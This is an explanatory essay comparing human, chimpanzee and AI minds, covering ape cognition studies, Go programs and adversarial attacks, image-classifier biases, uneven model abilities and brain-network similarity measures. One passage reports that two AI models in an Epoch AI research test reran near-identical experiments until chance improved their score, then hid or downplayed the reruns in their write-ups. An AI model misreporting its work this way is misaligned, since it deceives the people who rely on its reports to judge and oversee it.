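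Sceptics reply that the apes may only know a rule about behaviour, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. That rule would produce the same glances even if the apes had no idea of belief. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues weakened this explanation in 2019. They let some apes try out a screen that blocked the view and others a similar-looking screen that did not. Only the apes that knew the screen as opaque expected a man behind it to be mistaken. Still, the apes only glanced in the right direction, while a four-year-old can say where the man will look and why.

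### Apes brought up by people

People have also tried giving apes a human upbringing. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a seven-month-old chimpanzee called Gua and raised her alongside their baby son, Donald. At first Gua was quicker than Donald at some things, such as obeying simple spoken requests. But she never spoke, and Donald started to copy her food calls. The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months.

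Keith and Catherine Hayes kept a chimpanzee called Viki in their home for several years from the late 1940s and trained her to talk. She learned, only with great effort, to pronounce about four words, including "mama" and "cup". Chimpanzees have poor control over their voices, so this was not a fair test of her mind. In the 1970s, Herbert Terrace avoided this problem by having people teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. Nim learned about 125 signs, but his average utterance stayed below two signs long, whereas a child's sentences quickly become longer and more complex. When Terrace studied the video recordings, he found that Nim often just repeated what a teacher had signed.

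The bonobo Kanzi, who died in 2025, got further. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Bonobos Play Pretend?* describes him as the first nonhuman great ape considered to understand spoken English. He communicated by pressing symbols on a keyboard. *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (Bastos and Krupenye, 2026) used his grasp of English to test whether an ape can follow a game of pretend. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, then pretended to pour one cup back into the jug. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the correct cup 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

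Kanzi might have believed that the cup really contained juice. To check, the researchers offered him a cup of real juice and a cup of pretend juice, and he chose the real juice 77.8% of the time. In a third test, with an imaginary grape, he was right 68.9% of the time. The psychologist Paul Harris, quoted in Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, thinks comparing Kanzi with a two-year-old would be a big leap, because he only followed a game that people had set up, while children invent their own. Bastos and Krupenye limit their claim to what is possible for an ape brought up among humans. Kanzi's training may have created the ability or only made it possible to test.

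These projects involved only a few animals, and each had its own flaws. Nim, for example, had a long succession of teachers, which is a poor way to raise a child. But in every project, an animal with a brain much like ours was given a human upbringing and did not develop a human mind. The effect of an upbringing depends on the learner, and a learner whose brain looks only slightly different from a child's under the microscope can learn very different things in the same home.

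### Much in common, but not human

Chimpanzees have brains like ours and probably many similar motives, since they fear injury, form attachments and compete for rank, but they cannot do most human intellectual work. Language models can do a great deal of that work with a very different physical make-up and, as far as anyone knows, without fear of injury. Together, these cases are better evidence than either alone that a mind's abilities can be separated from its motives and physical make-up.

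The genome figures also show why a single score of likeness can mislead. Humans and chimpanzees differ by 1% or 15% depending on what is counted, and neither figure would let anyone predict that only humans would write books. A score for how closely a neural network resembles a brain could mislead in the same way. The network might share 90% of what researchers chose to measure, while the remaining 10% includes most of what makes a mind human.

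However, the comparison with chimpanzees cannot refute the claim that AGI must be humanlike, because chimpanzees are not general intelligences in the relevant sense. Someone who believes the claim could say that chimpanzees lack exactly what general intelligence needs, such as language and a talent for learning from others. They could add that any machine that acquired these abilities would become like us, and only machines could provide evidence against that.

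### Will AI be to us as we are to chimpanzees?

The other argument is about how far AI might surpass us. A brain three times the size of a chimpanzee's, with a few other changes, put humans in control of the planet and left chimpanzees unable to understand what we are doing. A machine might exceed us by at least as much, and on this view we would understand its plans no better than chimpanzees understand ours.

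In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding objects that humans gained two abilities that can only be gained once. One is symbolic language, which lets people form abstract concepts and build up sciences. The other is cumulative technology, in which each generation improves on the tools of the last. Chimpanzees use tools but do not build on one another's inventions in this way. Vinding calls each ability a step from zero to one. For example, physics may become more accurate, but no one can repeat the step from having no physics to having some.

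The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, also disputes the claim that we will understand future machines no better than goldfish understand us. He argues that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. Humans can think abstractly and already know a lot about minds in general from computer science, psychology and the study of animals. He therefore expects us to understand a lot about many kinds of mind, including some far more capable than our own.

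Vinding also questions the common picture in which all humans sit close together on a scale of intelligence, with AI far above. In chess, for example, Elo ratings predict how often one player will beat another. Vinding puts an early beginner at about 300, the highest rating any human has reached at 2,882, and the best possible machine at perhaps 3,600. The best human is therefore much further from a beginner than from the best possible machine. As another example, he repeats the claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, which the tests with practised people have since undermined.

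Brian Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that the human brain grew before culture did. People had brains of modern size long before anyone farmed or wrote. A big brain alone did not produce science, which supports Vinding's view that the gap between us and chimpanzees comes mostly from the work of many connected people over many generations. Tomasik also guesses that humans evolved gradually, since no child was vastly more intelligent than its parents. If so, the human case is a bad model for a single machine that suddenly leaps ahead of everyone.

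But the order of events can also support the other side. Culture needed a brain that could use it, as the failure to teach Nim suggests. It then took early humans a very long time to build up their culture because they had to invent everything themselves, whereas an AI can learn from what people have already written. If it could also copy a newly learned skill directly to a million other machines, its culture could accumulate much faster than ours. This would be a difference of degree, but a large enough one can matter as much as a new kind of ability.

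Vinding's chess figures also suggest that general understanding may help very little. He estimates that a player rated 700 points below their opponent would win about 1.5% of the time. The best human player knows the rules, understands the machine's aim and can often explain its moves afterwards, but would lose almost every game. Similarly, people might understand the physics and economics that constrain a powerful AI without being able to predict its next move or stop it.

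It is also uncertain whether there are any more steps from zero to one, like the acquisition of language. Before language existed, no animal could have named it as the thing it lacked, and we might also lack something we cannot name. Hanson and Vinding reasonably answer that abstract thought is general and can describe even what it cannot do, but nobody has proved that it can describe everything.

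The objection therefore works well against the claim that AI must be incomprehensible to us, but less well against the claim that AI could be far more powerful than we are. Neither claim settles whether AI will be humanlike. A machine could outthink us as easily as we outthink chimpanzees and still want many of the things people want, just as we share fear and affection with chimpanzees.

### One pair of species

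Yoo and colleagues estimate that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. This shared ancestry limits what we can learn about other minds from their similarities. If both species weigh evidence in similar ways, they most likely inherited the ability, so they count as one example of a mind that works this way rather than two. Finding a trait in animals such as crows and octopuses would be better evidence that intelligence requires it, because their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago and became intelligent independently.

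The comparison is also hard to interpret because humans differ from chimpanzees in several ways at once. Humans have larger brains, language, cumulative culture and an unusual readiness to cooperate. With only one pair of species to compare, no one can tell which difference contributed most to human intelligence, or whether a mind could have one without the others. Engineers can avoid this problem by changing a network one feature at a time.

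Machines share no ancestors with us. If a neural network represents the world as people do, the similarity must therefore come from something other than inheritance, such as the demands of the task, the design of the network, or the human writing and pictures it was trained on.

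## How do today's AI systems differ from human minds?

Some people expect AGI to be alien partly because the AI we already have is alien. Chatham House's *Combining AI's Power with Self-centered Human Nature Could Be Dangerous* (2019), an opinion piece, describes most useful AI systems as very good at one task and often useless at everything else, and says the best of them won games by methods that baffled human champions. Both descriptions were fair in 2019. The first no longer fits the leading models, which do many kinds of work. The second is still true in some cases, but several of the most famous differences between AI and people have turned out to be matters of degree, and newer models differ from us in other ways.

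### Game players

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. A Go player has roughly 250 legal moves at each turn, so no computer can check every line of play. AlphaGo used two neural networks to narrow the search. One gave each legal move a probability, which let the program ignore most of them. The other estimated who would win from a given position, so the program could judge a line of play without following it to the end. DeepMind first trained the move-picking network to imitate people, using about 30 million positions from human games. The program then played against itself, and training made it more likely to choose moves that had led to wins.

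AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game became famous. The program put the chance that a human would play it at about 1 in 10,000, and commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but it helped to win the game. AlphaGo had started by copying people, so a system that begins with human examples can still move beyond them once training rewards it for winning. Stone attributes such originality to the lack of a human teacher, but mistakenly names the program as AlphaGo Zero.

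AlphaGo Zero appeared in 2017 and started with only the rules of Go. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences people had worked out over centuries. But it mastered ladders, the zigzag chases taught in beginners' first lessons, only late in its training. Its knowledge of Go overlapped with ours, although it learned things in a different order.

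Later research found a weakness that strong human players don't share. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program of the same family. It won more than 97% of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo didn't detect until too late. The attacking program was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. Developers retrained KataGo on games of this kind, but newly trained attacking programs still beat it.

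Stone notes that world-class Go players have changed how they play in response to Go programs, so people could learn a good deal from moves they would not have found themselves. Chatham House expected such systems to lead to intelligence far beyond human comprehension, which was too pessimistic, at least for Go.

### Altered images

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image-classification network mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. In the best-known example, which Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues published the next year, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after they added a faint pattern.

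The trick works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose an attacker raises every input to a unit that has a positive weight by a small amount ε, and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. All these changes push the unit's total upwards:

change in total = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of size 0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.007, less than 1% of the range from black to white, in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by about 10.5. Random noise of the same strength would typically change it by only about 0.03, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. A real classifier has many layers, but it responds to small changes in a nearly additive way. The attacker works out which way to shift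 each number with the same calculation that training uses, applied to the pixels instead of the weights.

Momennejad describes a cruder attack, in which a patch next to an object changes the network's answer. Developers responded to such attacks by training networks on altered pictures with the correct labels. This made the networks more robust, but some then resisted pictures that mislead people, which is also unlike human vision. Momennejad writes that, as of 2022, no algorithm matched both people's successes and their failures on such images. One reason was that nobody had collected enough data on when people fail.

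Two later findings make the difference look smaller. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second, and the alterations pushed their answers in the same direction as the networks'. People recover when given more time. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on altered pictures with the wrong labels, so that a dog with a faint "cat" pattern counted as a cat. The network could then recognise unaltered pictures of cats. The faint patterns must therefore carry real information about what is in a picture, so the networks were using real clues, as people do, but relied on some that people can't see.

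### Texture and shape

Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which two clues disagreed, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They then counted how often a viewer went by shape:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

When an image's shape and texture conflicted, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, people classified it by shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, did so only 22% of the time. It usually went by texture instead, labeling the cat an elephant.

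Training rewards an image classifier for labelling pictures correctly, whatever clue it uses, and texture is often enough. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge demonstrated this with a network that processed images only in patches of 33 by 33 pixels and added up the evidence from each, ignoring how the patches fitted together. The correct label was still among its top five guesses 87.6% of the time.

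Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the training pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. When they trained the same type of network on these pictures, it went by shape 81% of the time. So the preference for texture came mostly from the training data, not from the design of the network. In 2023 a much larger Google model reached 87%. Paul Gavrikov and colleagues later tested models that take both pictures and text, and moved the share of answers based on shape from 49% to 72% just by rewording the question.

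Texture bias is therefore a difference of degree, and engineers know how to reduce it. But the shape share counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture, so a network could have the same shape share as people and still make mistakes that no person would.

### Broad but uneven abilities

AlphaGo could only play Go. The leading models of late 2026 prove major theorems, write large programs and discuss almost any subject. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software and similar tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives this length as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, a 1,440-fold increase in about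 four years.

A person who could do all this could also do many easier things that the models still get wrong. The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable's method gave no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then hid or played down the reruns in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably read the human paper during training did better, but did not fully solve the task.

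This test covered only one invention, and it was hard because Epoch AI chose a technique that had already worked. Most human researchers trying to find something equally good would presumably fail too. But other tests have had similar results. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help. The papers' original researchers scored the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections. The causes included poor judgment of what is worth publishing and a failure to abandon dead ends.

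Today's AI systems also show gaps in ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the verdict was "not yet". Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two newer models, then at the top of Epoch AI's overall ranking, also fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. Meanwhile, Ou and Chen (2026) report in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* that models which could barely beat that strategy game months earlier now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

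AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that the impressive results come mainly from tasks where success is easy to verify. Models' abilities may be uneven partly because developers can reward a model for millions of correct answers when a computer can check them, whereas good judgment about a research question is much harder to score. People are uneven too, and a brilliant mathematician may be hopeless at managing a project, but models combine abilities in unusual ways. We can usually infer something about a person's skill at easier tasks from their skill at a hard task of the same kind, but that inference is much less safe with a model.

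### Learning a language

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that children need under 100 million words to learn language, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. A child who hears 10 million words a year would need 100,000 years to hear the upper amount, one trillion words.

BabyLM is a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child might encounter, either 10 million or 100 million. Judges mostly test grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the keys to the cabinet are here" and "the keys to the cabinet is here". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The winners of the first contest outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. However, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026)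 compared the best entries and related models, and concluded that they generally remain below human level on syntax.

Bazin and colleagues also argue that the budget is less like a child's than it looks. Most of the models they review go through their data between three and ten times, so a model with a 100-million-word budget may process a billion words, while a child hears each sentence once. Much of the text is also nothing like what a toddler hears, and only about 10% of the second contest's winning mixture was speech from conversations with children. If the models learned as children do, such speech should help them, but it had mixed effects. Arranging the material from simple to complex did not reliably help either.

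The comparison is unfair to the models in other ways. A child often sees a dog while hearing the word "dog", and can follow a parent's gaze and gestures. Children may also start with some knowledge of how languages work, as the linguist Noam Chomsky argued, whereas a language model starts with random weights. And a large model is trained on trillions of words to learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages, not just the grammar of one language. The gap in the number of words is very large, but nobody knows how much of it would remain after accounting for these differences.

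### Learning after training

A person's brain changes with experience throughout life, but a language model's weights usually stay fixed once its developer releases it. The model can then use new information only if it is in the text the model is given, such as the conversation so far or notes it wrote earlier.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested whether AI models could learn a game by playing it repeatedly. Models played Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, up to 30 times in a row. They had the rulebook and were encouraged to take notes. In July, their scores did not improve with practice. They tried few of the possible decks of cards and kept making the same tactical mistakes. An expert could play for about 15 rounds before running out of cards, while the best models lasted 7.7 rounds and a player who moved at random lasted 5.3.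 A strategy guide helped the models complete only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives. The human benchmark of 20 objectives came from a single experienced player, and Epoch AI guessed that newcomers would start with 8 at most.

That result did not last long. In October, according to Epoch AI's page of work by the researcher *Benjamin Ou*, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. Since then, Ou has reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 (Neon and Carbon) made large gains across ten games, which no earlier model had managed. ByteDance Seed likewise found, using a set of long practical tasks called *EdgeBench*, that agents' speed of learning from their surroundings has doubled about every three months. Models' ability to learn from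 practice therefore now differs from people's mainly in degree, though models still store what they learn in a different way.

### Memory and bodies

Notes can preserve facts between conversations, as a diary can, but a model that rereads its notes doesn't remember the events in them. Unlike a person, one model can also hold many conversations at the same time, none of which has access to the others. Stone adds that a brain stays active between conversations, while a language model stops. This is less true of agents, which may work for days without a human message, but they also stop when the task ends.

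Language models also have no body, so they learn about burns from descriptions rather than from touching something hot. Language can make up for some missing experience. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2021 that people born blind understand why objects have the colours they do about as well as sighted people. But the blind participants still had bodies that could feel hunger and pain, so the study doesn't show what a mind without a body would lack.

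Unlike people, today's chatbots have no body and no continuous personal past. These are differences in kind, but they are also design choices. Engineers can put a model in a robot or keep updating its weights, so these differences are weak evidence about what AGI must be like.

### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, but its explanation of how it got the answer describes the method taught in school. To trace its steps, Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute model in which 30 million "features" replace part of the original's computation. Each feature tends to activate for something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9.

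On the rough path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated one for "the sum ends in 5". Both paths are needed to reach 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close enough to 92. Neither path includes a step like writing down 5 and carrying 1. Like many people, though, the model had memorised the sums of single digits.

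The feature for 6 + 9 also became active in texts that never mentioned addition. In one, the model had to predict the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998, which confirmed that the feature affected the answer.

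The same features appeared when the researchers traced the conversation in which the model said it had carried the 1. The evidence is limited because the stand-in is an imperfect copy of the model, and the method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Other models make mistakes that the school method avoids. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that the models they tested look only one digit ahead to decide whether to carry. A model that writes the answer to 147 + 255 from left to right must choose the first digit before it has worked out the rest. If it looks only at the tens, which add up to 9, it will see no need to carry and start with a 3. But the units add up to 12, which turns that 9 into a 10 and makes the answer 402. A child who works from right to left would have carried both times before reaching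 the hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues found that models made errors in exactly these cases, and made many more when adding several numbers.

People also misdescribe how they reach decisions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. About 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, yet none mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified their choice by citing details that only the rejected face had.

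Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases draw on common beliefs about why anyone would act that way. In several of their studies, outsiders who only heard about the situation guessed the same reasons that the participants gave. Lindsey and colleagues propose something similar for Claude, which learned to explain sums from other people's explanations. Humans, too, can therefore give false but plausible accounts of their own thinking.

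People are better at reporting how they reached an answer when they worked it out in slow, deliberate steps. Someone who adds 36 and 60 and then takes away 1 can usually say so, and Robert Siegler found in 1987 that children's reports of how they had added fitted the time they took. Claude gave a wrong account of how it had done a similar sum, but it had produced the answer without writing down any steps, so a fairer comparison might be with a person who recognises a face and can't say how. On this evidence, the difference between people and Claude is a matter of how much of the process each can report.

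### Does it matter how a machine learns?

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake and three colleagues argued that how a machine learns matters even if it gets the right answers. One of their examples was Frostbite, a video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A DeepMind network that had practised for about 924 hours scored less than a tenth as much as a human player who had practised for two. Later versions came close to the human score, but with the same amount of practice as the first network.

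Lake and colleagues stressed that a person who has learned to play the game can also immediately pursue a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or stopping just short of the next level. The network had learned to maximise its score and would have needed retraining for each new goal. They traced the human advantage to an early understanding of physical objects and other people's goals, and to the ability to build mental models of causes and assemble new ideas from familiar parts. A program that Lake had helped to develop supported this explanation. It treated handwritten characters as combinations of pen strokes, and after one example of an unfamiliar character it could pick out a second example from among 20 characters with an error rate of 3.3%, against 4.5% for people.

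That program could only do handwriting. In a published reply, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind accepted much of the list of human abilities, but argued that machines should learn them instead of having engineers build them in. Later results have mostly supported this view. In 2021 a system called EfficientZero beat the typical human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, by learning its own model of how each game works, though Frostbite remained one of its weak games. Language models can also take on a new goal from a sentence of instructions, and nobody programmed them with a theory of objects or of other minds.

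The argument about hidden differences has held up better. KataGo matched and surpassed human champions for years before anyone found the ring trick, because ordinary games never tested for it. Equal scores show only that two players handle the tested situations equally well, and if they learned in different ways, that is a reason to expect their performance to differ in other situations. Developers can train on whatever situations turn out to cause trouble. Epoch AI thinks that focused training could probably have fixed the models' poor play at Earthborne Rangers, and that AI companies had not made it a priority. But someone has to find a weakness before developers can train against it, and even retraining KataGo on the known attack did not stop new ones.

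## Do artificial networks come to represent the world as brains do?

Two systems can get the same answers in different ways, so researchers also compare what happens inside them. They present the same pictures or sentences to a network and a person, record activity in the network and the person's brain, and check whether the patterns correspond. Networks and brains share many features, including some that nobody programmed. How much they share, and whether they become more alike as networks become more capable, depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

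### Predicting a brain from a network

The most common measure is brain predictivity, which many papers call brain alignment. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 recent studies that used fMRI, a type of scan that tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, and 22 of them relied on this measure. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and takes a reading from each about every two seconds. While a person listens to a story, say, researchers run the transcript through a language model and record the activity of its units. They then look for weights that turn the model's activity into the activity of a voxel:

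predicted activity = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d

Here a₁ to a_d are the activities of the model's units. The researchers fit a separate set of weights for each voxel using most of the story, then use them to predict the voxel's response to a part they held back. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded activity.

Brain scans contain noise that no model could predict. Researchers therefore estimate the highest score a model could get, called the noise ceiling, often from how well other people's scans predict a given person's. They then divide the model's score by this ceiling. If a model's predictions correlate with a voxel's activity at 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.4, the normalised score is 0.75.

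A linear map is flexible enough to hide large differences between a network and a brain. Suppose a network has 1,000 units and only ten of them carry information that helps predict a voxel's activity. The fit can set the other 990 weights close to zero, and the network will score about as well as one made up of those ten units alone. A high score is therefore good evidence that the network contains the information in a form that is easy to extract, but much weaker evidence that it organises that information as the brain does.

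### Comparing similarities

The second approach needs no fitting. Researchers take a set of items and measure how similar a network's responses are for each pair. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, do this by multiplying the two patterns of activity unit by unit and adding up the results. This gives a table of similarities, called a kernel, with one row and one column per item. A brain scan with thousands of voxels and a network with a few hundred units produce tables of the same size, so the tables are easy to compare.

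A popular way to compare whole tables is centred kernel alignment (CKA). It subtracts the averages from both tables and then computes a kind of correlation between them, which reaches 1 if the tables match except for their overall scale. Neighbour overlap is less demanding. For each item, it takes the k most similar items in each system and counts what share of them the two systems have in common:

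overlap = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / k)

Here is an invented example with five items and k = 2:

| Item | Nearest two in the network | Nearest two in the brain | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, car | 1/2 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2/2 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2/2 |
| Car | bus, wolf | bus, cat | 1/2 |
| Bus | car, wolf | car, cat | 1/2 |

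The average is 0.7, but two unrelated systems would average 0.5 by chance because each item has only four possible neighbours. In general, if k nearest neighbours are compared for each of n items, the chance level is k/(n − 1). With 10 neighbours among 1,000 items, it is 10/999, or about 1%.

Neighbour overlap ignores exact distances. If three items lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a cat in one system and at 1, 4 and 9 in the other, their order is the same, so the cat has the same nearest neighbours in both. CKA would still measure a difference. Much of the recent dispute is about whether such differences matter.

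### Edges, objects and grid cells

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that many cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges at a particular angle. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a simple network to reconstruct small patches of nature photographs with as few active units as possible. Its units became edge detectors, each tuned to a position and an angle, although nothing in the training specified edges. Networks that learn to classify photographs develop similar detectors in their first layers. This is probably the clearest case of a network and a brain developing the same representation independently. A plausible explanation is that edges are an efficient way to describe natural scenes.

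Later stages of vision are harder to explain. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared thousands of networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area that helps to recognise objects. Networks that were better at categorising objects were also better at predicting how the monkeys' neurons responded, although none had been trained on brain data. The best network accounted for about half of the variation that any model could have explained.

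That trend did not continue. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that as image classifiers had become more accurate, they had become worse at predicting the activity of neurons in the same area. The trade-off disappeared when the researchers trained networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, which suggests that the newer classifiers had been gaining accuracy from clues people don't use. In 2024 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf trained more than 600 vision networks under controlled conditions. As the networks got larger, their behaviour kept becoming more humanlike, but their ability to predict neural activity levelled off.

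Researchers have also disputed what makes a network develop grid cells. These are neurons, first described in rats in 2005, that fire whenever the animal reaches any of a set of places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. In 2018 two groups trained networks to keep track of their position from their speed and direction, and both found units that behaved somewhat like grid cells. In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested whether learning to navigate was enough to produce them by training thousands of networks with different settings. Most learned the task, but few developed grid cells, and whether they did depended on design choices, especially how the researchers encoded the correct position during training. Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had built some of the earlier models, replied that their theory explained which choices would produce grids.

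Even if that reply is right, the original inference fails, because a network can solve the task without grid cells. There is also a risk of selection bias, since researchers who adjust a network until it resembles a brain, and then publish, will find a resemblance whether or not the task requires one.

In the best-known study of language, from 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings of people reading and listening. The best models predicted nearly all the explainable variation in some of the data, and models that were better at predicting the next word tended to be better at predicting brain activity. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined these data in 2024 and found that part of this success arose because scans taken close together in time resemble each other. When they split the scans at random into training and test sets, a feature that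 recorded only which scans were close in time did better than a large language model. A model's ability to predict brain activity is therefore informative only when researchers have ruled out such shortcuts.

### Do better models resemble the brain more?

Vertebrates and octopuses independently evolved camera-like eyes because both had to form an image. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, argue that something similar is happening to AI. They compared 630 networks with fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. The 594 vision networks processed the photographs, while the 36 language models processed human-written captions. Networks that performed better tended to be more similar to the brain, as measured by CKA, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. Squaring these correlations shows that about 79% of the variation in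 performance is associated with similarity to the brain for language models, and about 28% for vision models.

Shen and colleagues also followed some networks through training and found that their similarity to the brain rose before their performance did. They suggest that brainlike representations may be a necessary step towards greater ability. The order is weak evidence for this, because a network has to learn something about its data before it can do well on a test, and that early learning might raise the similarity score without being necessary for what comes later. The language models also ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Larger models tend to have wider layers, and width alone can raise a CKA score unless researchers correct for it.

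Brain predictivity has a similar problem with size, because a wider model gives the linear fit more features to use. López-Cardona and colleagues describe studies in which larger models predicted brain activity better, with gains that shrank as the models grew. They also describe a study by Lin and colleagues in which the benefit of scale shrank or even reversed when trained models were compared with untrained ones of the same size and design. Another study they review found that models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, predicted brain activity nearly as well as models trained on billions.

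In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) looked for the size beyond which larger language models no longer predict brain activity better. They used brain scans of nine people listening to stories, and models from three families with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters differed by an average of 0.000, while the 1.5 billion model scored 0.073 lower. The other families showed the same pattern.

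This counts against the idea that language models keep becoming more brainlike as they become more capable, but there are two reasons for caution. The 3-billion-parameter model already had a normalised score of 0.924, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also gave the models at most 20 preceding words of context, so a larger model's better ability to process long stories could hardly help it.

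The fit was also very flexible. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model represents each word with 2,048 numbers, and the researchers combined readings from four time points, so they fitted 8,192 weights per voxel to only 3,737 scans. A penalty on large weights kept the fit from memorising the scans, and the test on new scans would have revealed any memorisation. But a method this flexible may be unable to distinguish a good model of the brain from a slightly better one.

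Oota and colleagues then removed half the weights of the 3-billion-parameter model, which lowered its brain-prediction score only from 0.924 to 0.907. Most methods of storing the weights less precisely also made little difference to the score, although they harmed the model's handling of grammar, word forms and the structure of longer passages. The smallest models kept much of their language ability but predicted brains clearly worse. So either brain predictivity or language ability can decline without a similar decline in the other.

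### Models trained to predict the brain badly

An experiment might show whether a model needs its similarity to the brain, which a correlation cannot. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained three fairly small language models (BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters) to predict brain activity badly. The brain scans came from eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book and six people reading stories from a radio show.

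They attached a small component that learned to predict the scans from the model's internal activity. Each time the component improved, they adjusted the model's weights to make its activity less useful for that prediction, while continuing to train the model to predict text. This procedure could damage a model for reasons unrelated to brains, so they also trained control models in the same way but shuffled the scans so that they no longer corresponded to the text. The control models continued to predict brain activity well.

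Merlin and Toneva then ran more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and the structure of longer passages. Overall, the control models did better on significantly more of the tests. The result was clear for BERT and Llama but weak for GPT-2, where it narrowly missed significance with one set of scans and was inconsistent with the other. The control models also did better in each of the five areas of language, but none of those differences was significant when averaged across models.

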